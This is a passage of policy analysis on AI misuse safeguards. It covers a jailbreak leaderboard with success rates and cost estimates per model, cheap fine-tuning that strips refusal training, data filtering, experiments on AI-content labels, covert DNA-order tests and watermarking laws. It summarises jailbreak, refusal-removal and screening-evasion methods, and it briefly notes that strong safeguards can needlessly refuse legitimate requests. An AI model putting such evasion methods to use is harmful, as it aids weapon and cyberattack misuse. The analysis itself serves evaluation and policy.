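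The researchers began with 67 simple jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted them as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least three-quarters.

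From the random attacks, the team estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
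| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. Breaking it for cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24. The true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher, because the automatic graders missed about 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers recognised and wrongly counted only about 2 per cent of the failures as successes. But the graders didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, so the counts measure how often the models complied more than how dangerous their answers were.

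*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack. But zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, some 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one of them by this method, not the price of the cheapest attack.

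Timm and colleagues also used only attacks fixed in advance, leaving out methods that adjust to the model's answers. Those methods can be especially effective against strong safeguards but cost much more to run. The tests also covered only chat, not agentic tasks. These exclusions probably explain why they found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK AI Security Institute found some for both. The leaderboard compares how well models resist cheap, widely available attacks, whereas the Institute tested what a skilled attacker can do with time and close access.

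The ranking covers models as of July 2026, and several of these companies have since released newer ones. It is still useful for comparing companies, because the best- and worst-defended models were on sale at the same time.

### Why safeguards differ so much between companies

The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public attack competition to test whether more capable models are better at recognising attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes most of the variation to the effort and money companies put into building and testing their defences.

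The leaderboard supports the same conclusion. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, even though the newer model was as weak or weaker in the other four areas. The company could evidently close a gap when it worked on one, or at least the technology didn't prevent it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A competitor could have done the same, but it would have had fewer people to work on features that customers pay for.

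*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the point more strongly: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That is mostly right for the cheap attacks in this test, but less convincing for expert attacks, which still succeed against companies that have made the effort. Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate requests, which the leaderboard doesn't measure because all 360 of its requests were harmful. A company with weaker safeguards might have neglected them or given more weight to helping ordinary users.

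AI companies have an incentive to keep safeguards weak, because needless refusals drive away customers while the harm from misuse falls mostly on third parties. The gap in safeguards between companies is therefore partly an institutional problem, even though the missing safeguards are technical.

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which would list attacks and require a company to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of them reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Every defence needed to pass is already public and in use at a competitor. Failing would therefore show that a model lacks protection its rivals have, though a model that passed could still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The list would need regular updates, which FAR.AI promises, because otherwise a company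 could pass by training its model against those particular attacks.

A rule like this could add more protection than further research at the leading companies. An attacker who can choose among the four models needs $58, and making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't change that. If Grok 4.5 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure would rise to $278. If both matched the other two models, it would rise above $14,000. But the calculation includes only hosted models, and an attacker can also download a model.

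### How much retraining undoes refusals

Some open-weight models help with cyberattacks without a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance. It was far less capable at these tasks than the leading American models, which limited the damage it could do.

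Removing refusal training from an open-weight model is cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat on a single graphics processor for under $200, far less than Meta had spent on making it safe. The retrained model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests and kept its general abilities.

Hosting a model doesn't prevent this if the company lets customers retrain it. In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's own retraining service on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make the model answer nearly any harmful request. Retraining on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A host can screen the data that customers upload, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

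Both experiments are old, and developers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported only limited progress, even in exploratory academic work. Its experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended hosted models, and much faster than well-defended ones. Hosting therefore gives a company the chance to protect a model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

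### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

Refusal training mainly changes whether a model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge where someone could recover it. Filtering the training data could be more durable because the model never acquires the knowledge.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and co-authors trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, leaving texts related to biological threats out of the training data for some. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

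The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore removes what a model can recall, but not its ability to read and apply a document. This weakness is greater in a highly capable model than in one of this size, because the capable model can do more with the same document. An attacker would still have to find the document, which is an obstacle for a novice but probably not for an expert.

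Later evidence on durability is less encouraging. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering removed the dangerous abilities while sparing useful ones, but the protection didn't necessarily survive retraining. How long it lasts may depend on the type of model and how easily an attacker can obtain the missing data.

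Moonshot applied the idea to a much larger model in the same month. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts, which makes it possible to measure their effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

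| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Without the cuts, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than the previous model's, so they removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still completed more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

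General programming skill probably explains much of what remained. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how it works, and Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents. Even if a developer deletes descriptions of attacks, it can't delete the programming knowledge behind them without ruining the product. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

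Moonshot's figures also don't show how much of the lost ability retraining would restore. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to restore it. Retraining a model this large is expensive, which would deter many individuals but not a government.

The filtering achieved Moonshot's stated aim. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which attackers could already get. Without the filtering, it would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points on this test and raised the level of hacking ability available in a free download. Because attackers can use DeepSeek's model instead, the security benefit is closer to 4.8 points than to 9.5.

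## Experiments on disclosure labels and on DNA order screening

Once a capable model is free to download, preventing harm falls largely to people outside the company that made it. A viewer has to take account of a label marking a picture as AI-made, and a DNA supplier has to question a suspicious order. Researchers can test these institutional fixes by experiment too, for example by showing a label to only some people or placing a suspicious order to see whether it arrives.

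### Labels on arguments and labels on pictures

Provenance laws are based on the assumption that people judge content better when they know AI made it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this assumption on written arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed each of 1,601 Americans one message. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author.

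Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so people hadn't overlooked it.

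This result is only limited evidence against labelling. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and it isn't a mistake to find a sound argument convincing regardless of who wrote it. The label also presented the model favourably, as an expert. A plainer label on a false or manipulative message might have a larger effect.

Labels do seem to matter for misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which more than 7,500 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some posts had a process label, describing how the image was made, and others had a harm label, warning that the content could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim compared with no label, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on how likely people said they were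 to engage with the post.

The two findings are compatible. People treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so learning that a machine made it weakens that evidence. The strength of an argument about college athletes doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

A label's wording also affects who has to apply it. Software that detects a watermark can label a picture "AI-generated" automatically, but a watermark can't show that a picture is misleading. A person has to check that, which takes time and can lead to disputes. Provenance laws mostly concern process labels such as "AI-generated", which are easier to apply but address deception less directly.

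### Effects on unlabelled fakes and labelled truths

Warning labels on only some items can also make people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research on this implied truth effect, which persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Labels therefore reduce deception overall only if enough fakes carry them. Suppose, for illustration, that a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 points, while the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 2 points. Labelling then reduces average belief in fakes only if more than a sixth of them are labelled. Low coverage is a real problem because people who set out to deceive are the least likely to label their work.

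Labels can also make people doubt true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* points out that a label may lead people to confuse whether a picture is authentic with whether the accompanying claim is true. For example, if a charity illustrates an accurate statistic about floods with an AI-made picture, readers who see the label may doubt the statistic.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, cites recent experiments that found two side effects of labels. In one, a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, labels lowered belief in false claims that came with AI-made images, but also in true ones. Labels also made false claims with human-made images more believable. Even perfect labelling of AI content would not prevent this, since an old photograph with a false caption needs no AI label.

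Readers sometimes form the wrong belief even when the label is accurate. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit and some AI images had a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the versions. But many participants thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Participants who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whichever image they had seen. The belief may not have caused this gap, because people who distrust the outlet may also be quicker to suspect its pictures.

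Disclosure can therefore drive readers away from an honest publisher without protecting them from other publishers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Political campaigns face a similar penalty. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes a New York University experiment that put the labels Michigan and Florida require on ads for fictional candidates. If a label mainly harms the candidate who complies, campaigns have a reason to leave it off. A legal penalty can offset that incentive, but only if someone can detect that the label is missing.

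### The covert purchase test

Biology safeguards in AI models are meant to keep dangerous advice from an attacker. DNA order screening comes later, when the attacker needs physical material to carry out the plan. If an order matches a listed dangerous sequence, the supplier is supposed to check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Outsiders have been testing DNA order screening for twenty years. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2009, several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol for checking orders and customers.

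Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a much larger test. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes how the team approached 38 suppliers and ordered separate pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. The team also ordered pieces of the gene for ricin, a poison, from some of the suppliers. American law restricts the complete sequences but not the pieces. Esvelt (2024) said in Senate testimony that the FBI had approved the test. The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology, and gave the office address of a non-profit that had no laboratory.

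Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped. Only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It had noticed the ricin but shipped the influenza pieces without comment. Together the suppliers sent enough material to cover the virus's genome several times.

The team gave law enforcement several weeks to speak to the suppliers, then ordered again from eight American companies outside the IGSC. This time it didn't disguise the influenza DNA. All eight shipped it, and none verified the customer's identity or asked for authorisation.

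Members of the IGSC did little better than other companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that 12 of the 13 members tested shipped their orders. By subtraction, 24 of the 25 non-members did too. The two groups received differently designed orders, so the comparison is only rough.

Several IGSC members told the team that they had detected the controlled sequences but shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. They couldn't see what the same customer had ordered elsewhere. Some added that if they held up legal orders to ask for authorisation, customers would move to less careful competitors.

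The test showed that a customer with no apparent need for the material could buy it from nearly every supplier approached. According to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC called the test misleading. The result doesn't show that 36 companies have useless software. A supplier that shipped may have missed the sequence, or noticed it and chosen not to ask questions, and Edison and colleagues acknowledge that they usually couldn't tell which. No supplier broke the law by shipping. The team also didn't make a virus, which is much harder than buying the DNA, and many people now have some immunity to relatives of the 1918 strain.

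There is little reason to think that the other suppliers are stricter. The team chose companies in countries that American officials had approved, and didn't test Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 suppliers worldwide that found public evidence of screening at only 69, though some of the others may screen without saying so. The Institute for Progress reports a more recent but much smaller test. In 2025, its strategy's authors had a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a coworking space, and nobody asked them any questions.

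The deterrence model predicts such results, because a supplier that ships legal pieces faces no penalty, so even a small risk of losing a customer is enough to discourage it from asking questions. There is some evidence from France that suppliers respond when this changes. In 2024, French authorities drew suppliers' attention to a rule covering certain pieces of dangerous pathogens. Edison and colleagues report that many more suppliers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools, although the same companies had earlier turned down free ones.

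They give no figures for this increase, and Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, which offers a free screening tool, so independent confirmation would be useful. The French rule also has a gap, because it applies only above a certain length and the pieces in the covert test were shorter.

### AI-redesigned proteins and the software patch

The pieces in the covert test came from known organisms, but AI protein-design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles the entry on a supplier's list and may still work.

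The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and his colleagues first tried this in 2023, when they used AI to generate alternative versions of ricin and submitted the designs to four DNA companies for screening. Nearly all the designs passed. When Horvitz's team took the results to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to circulate the paper.

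The researchers kept the details private and assembled a group that included DNA suppliers and developers of screening software. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of redesigned variants got past the existing tools in the larger study that followed. The group then wrote and installed patches, after which the tools caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The group published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop.

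That figure relies on computer predictions of which variants would work, since the researchers didn't make the dangerous proteins. About 3 per cent also went undetected, which could matter if an attacker can submit many designs. But a later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current AI tools may struggle to change a protein enough to evade patched software while keeping it functional.

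In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers then examined the weakness behind the covert test. They divided 5,505 sequences, mostly redesigned, into about 700,000 pieces and ran them through the four patched tools. Two tools detected even short pieces reliably without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but different versions of both did better.

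Wittmann and colleagues chose redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a recognisable sequence usually doesn't hide it, but it doesn't show how many redesigned sequences escape detection altogether. The researchers also warn that these tools will stop working if AI becomes able to design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it resembles, isn't ready for use.

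For now, the software is better than the way many suppliers use it. Suppose a supplier's software flags half of all dangerous orders and its staff follow up one flag in ten. The supplier then stops 5 per cent of dangerous orders. A patch that raises detection to 97 per cent would increase this only to 9.7 per cent, whereas following up nine flags in ten with the old software would increase it to 45 per cent. The patch becomes much more useful once the supplier has a reason to act on the flags.

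### Where screening rules stand in late 2026

No American, British or EU-wide law yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The United States has come closest, through conditions on research funding that an advisory board recommended in 2006 and the government adopted in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

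The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with government-tested software and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will also test the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution.

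| Place | Position in late 2026 | Is screening mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New federal policy, in full force from October 2027 | Only for purchases by federally funded researchers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 | No |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act from December 2025 | Not yet, though France has a national rule |

The American policy addresses much of what went wrong in the covert test, because a certified supplier that asks no questions risks losing its federally funded customers. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The covert customer, who claimed to work for a small non-profit, could still have ordered from an uncertified supplier.

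*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, cites specialists who see further gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for DNA-printing machines apply only to new ones, while many older machines are already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

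A law covering all American suppliers would close the largest gap, and bills to do this are before both chambers of Congress. They have unusual support from the industry they would regulate. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This fits what suppliers told Esvelt's team, that a careful company benefits from a rule that binds its careless competitors.

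The European proposal is broader. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) says it would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. They also argue that American rules can influence foreign suppliers, which will have to comply if they want to sell to American buyers, who account for 30 to 40 per cent of worldwide purchases.

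Better rules would still need testing. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target that, by 2030, 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic covert tests. Some of the suppliers that shipped to Esvelt's team identified the sequences and sent them anyway, so they would have counted towards that target. A more useful target would count the orders that suppliers stopped or referred to the authorities.

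In Gallegos and colleagues' study, nearly all the readers who saw the AI label believed it, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded readers who saw no label. Like the DNA suppliers, these readers had the information they were supposed to act on but little reason to act differently. A government can give suppliers a reason, with a fine or the loss of customers, and can check the result by placing another covert order. It can't penalise readers for believing a labelled message, so a disclosure law has to rely on the label's wording and on how much of the surrounding content is labelled.

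## What happened when marking AI content became law

European and Californian laws requiring companies to mark AI content both took effect on 2 August 2026. Marking had been voluntary until then, and some companies began only when it became compulsory. But the public still has few reliable ways to check for the marks.

### When marking was voluntary

OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text about three years before EU law required one, and chose not to use it. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that internal documents described it as 99.9 per cent effective on long enough texts. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't. OpenAI publicly explained that people could defeat the watermark by translating a text or having another model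 reword it. The company also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

A law can't make a watermark harder to remove, but one that also binds rivals weakens the commercial reason for withholding it.

Google added a text watermark to Gemini without waiting for a law. In the first half of 2026, it was still the only company with one in production, according to an industry survey by the newsletter writer mvidmar.

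Marking was more common for images. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38 per cent marked their output adequately in early 2025. The share of pictures marked could be different, because one popular generator can make more pictures than dozens of obscure ones. But someone who wants an unmarked picture needs only one generator, and about 30 of the 50 had inadequate marking or none.

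Marking a picture informs viewers only if the site where they see it detects the mark and displays a label. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label such content, but they labelled only 169 of the posts (33 per cent). Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app AI tool.

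In a smaller test the same month, the *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-made video, with Content Credentials attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out.

Indicator repeated its audit in spring 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved. These rates probably overstate how much AI content the platforms label, because pictures from a generator that adds no marks are harder to recognise.

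Some failures began with the generators. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the C2PA standard but didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to its own images. In other cases, a platform could read the metadata but didn't show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading advocate of the standard, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms used the data only internally. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, said in 2026 that platforms had the talent to adopt the standard at once and "simply need the will to prioritize it". The main obstacle at this step, then, was incentives.

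### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the type of content. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use these systems to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

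The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns Article 50(2) into engineering requirements. A file that can carry metadata generally needs two marks, a signed record and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Companies don't have to mark very short passages, but they do have to mark text longer than 200 tokens. Watermarks are less reliable at this length, according to both the Code and tests by Nemecek and colleagues, so the Code lets a company restrict its text detector to verified experts.

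Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own documented tests to demonstrate compliance, and regulators can review those tests. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that they may face more requests for information.

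About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, TikTok, DeepSeek and the maker of Grok were not on the list.

California's AI Transparency Act covers fewer kinds of content but is more specific about what a mark must contain. China's labelling rules are older than both and require many of the visible labels that California left optional.

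| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California's AI Transparency Act | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Audio, images, video and text | Images, video and audio | Audio, images, video and text |
| Companies covered | Providers of any size on the EU market | At first, providers with over a million monthly users; since 30 September, any provider whose system is publicly accessible in the state | Online services that generate or distribute AI content |
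| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required in a file's metadata |
| Visible label | A separate duty on those who use the system | Optional at first, then dropped | Required where content could mislead the public |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other Chinese laws |

Under California's law, a hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made a given picture, video or recording. Only public authorities can sue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's analysis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users, and sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that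 don't add the hidden mark. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data to what they capture.

China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks and label what they find. The authorities were already enforcing related rules before these took effect. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 items. The campaign also targeted fraud and impersonation, so these totals are weak evidence about labelling, and they don't show what share of AI content goes unlabelled.

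### What companies did after 2 August

Anthropic sold Claude for years without a text watermark but now marks text from every new model. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents this as a commitment under the EU Code. The marking applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. United Nations University attributes this choice to cost, since running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. An EU rule has therefore changed Claude's output in countries with no such law.

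Anthropic also added watermarks to models it had released earlier. By November, 14 of the 18 models on its list had watermarks, or were about to get them, both in Anthropic's own products and through cloud partners. A watermarked model can still produce text that isn't reliably marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, may do so if a developer changes the settings that control how varied its word choices are.

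Many users were angry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and others feared that the watermark would make Claude choose worse words, a claim that experts rejected. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the critics were right to be upset but chose the wrong target. Google had already been marking Gemini's text with much less protest. Masnick instead blames lawmakers for trying to stop a wave of deepfakes that proved minor, and for burdening people who use AI responsibly.

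Detection lagged well behind marking. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with audiences large enough for the Californian law to apply. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and several makers of AI voices, music and avatars. Seven of the 13 didn't seem to have a dedicated public detector. Of the detectors that existed, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator.

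The audit took place within weeks of the start date, and companies may have improved since. But California had passed its law in 2024, so they'd had plenty of time to prepare. The task was also much easier than detecting AI content in general, because each company only had to recognise marks it had added itself.

The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reported that day that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who worked on OpenAI's unreleased watermark, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective detectors for the public.

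The law allows some of what disappointed Aaronson. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking file metadata, but its text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and to businesses that need it for their own compliance. A reader who suspects that Claude wrote an anonymous article still can't check. The Code permits this restriction, and California's law doesn't cover text.

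### How far the laws explain the change

The timing suggests that the laws caused at least some of the new marking. Anthropic started marking content when the EU duty began and named the law as its reason. Its marking of older models is stronger evidence, because adding a watermark to products people already used risked losing customers for no obvious commercial gain, and the EU's December deadline applied to those products. OpenAI's behaviour is also consistent with this. It withheld its watermark when rivals had none, then signed a code that requires one from every signatory that generates text.

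Other facts make the laws' contribution harder to measure. Google marked text voluntarily, so companies can have their own reasons to mark content. Four of the five platforms improved between Indicator's first two audits, before the European and Californian laws took effect. They may have been preparing for regulation, reacting to embarrassment over the first audit, or finishing work already under way. The two laws also began on the same day by design. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) quotes a Californian lawmaker who called the coordination unprecedented. Because of the shared start date, nobody can separate the two laws' effects on a company that both cover.

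Anthropic marked text worldwide, which removed another useful comparison. If it had marked text only in Europe, researchers could have used its American output as a control group.

The available studies also measure different things. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted generators that mark their output, Indicator's first two audits counted labels on platforms, and its August audit with WITNESS tested detectors. None of them measured the same thing before and after the laws began. The most direct before-and-after comparison would be to retest the same 50 image generators. If the share that mark their output had risen well above 38 per cent, especially among companies that had never shown interest in marking, the increase would be hard to explain without the laws.

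### Can the laws work if people remove the marks or use other models?

People can remove the marks. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that someone has already shown how to remove Claude's watermark. Anthropic could suspend the person's account or sue for breach of contract, though CREATe doubts that it would want the bad publicity. California has since passed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists among the measures signed on 30 September.

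Such a ban could work against a business that strips marks from millions of files, since the authorities can find and fine it, but it can't do much about a student who paraphrases an essay at home. The better reply to this objection is that most people never try to remove a mark, and image watermarks, at least, survive ordinary edits.

Models that the laws can't reach in practice are a harder problem. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies all running the same open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's. If each company obeys the EU law and marks its text with its own secret key, a reader has to check a text with a hundred detectors to find out whether it came from any of the companies.

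Even a website that ran all hundred detectors would have trouble with false alarms. Suppose each detector wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given human text is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Bringing the combined rate back to one in a thousand would require each detector to wrongly flag only about one human text in 100,000. With the word-counting detector described earlier, this means raising the threshold for *z* from about 3.1 to 4.3. Since *z* grows with the square root of a text's length, a marked text would have to be nearly twice as long to reach the new threshold.

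Hosts could avoid this by sharing a key, or by adding an identifier for the right detector to the watermark. Either solution requires competitors to cooperate, and a shared key is also easier to leak. The Code encourages shared infrastructure but doesn't require a single place to check content.

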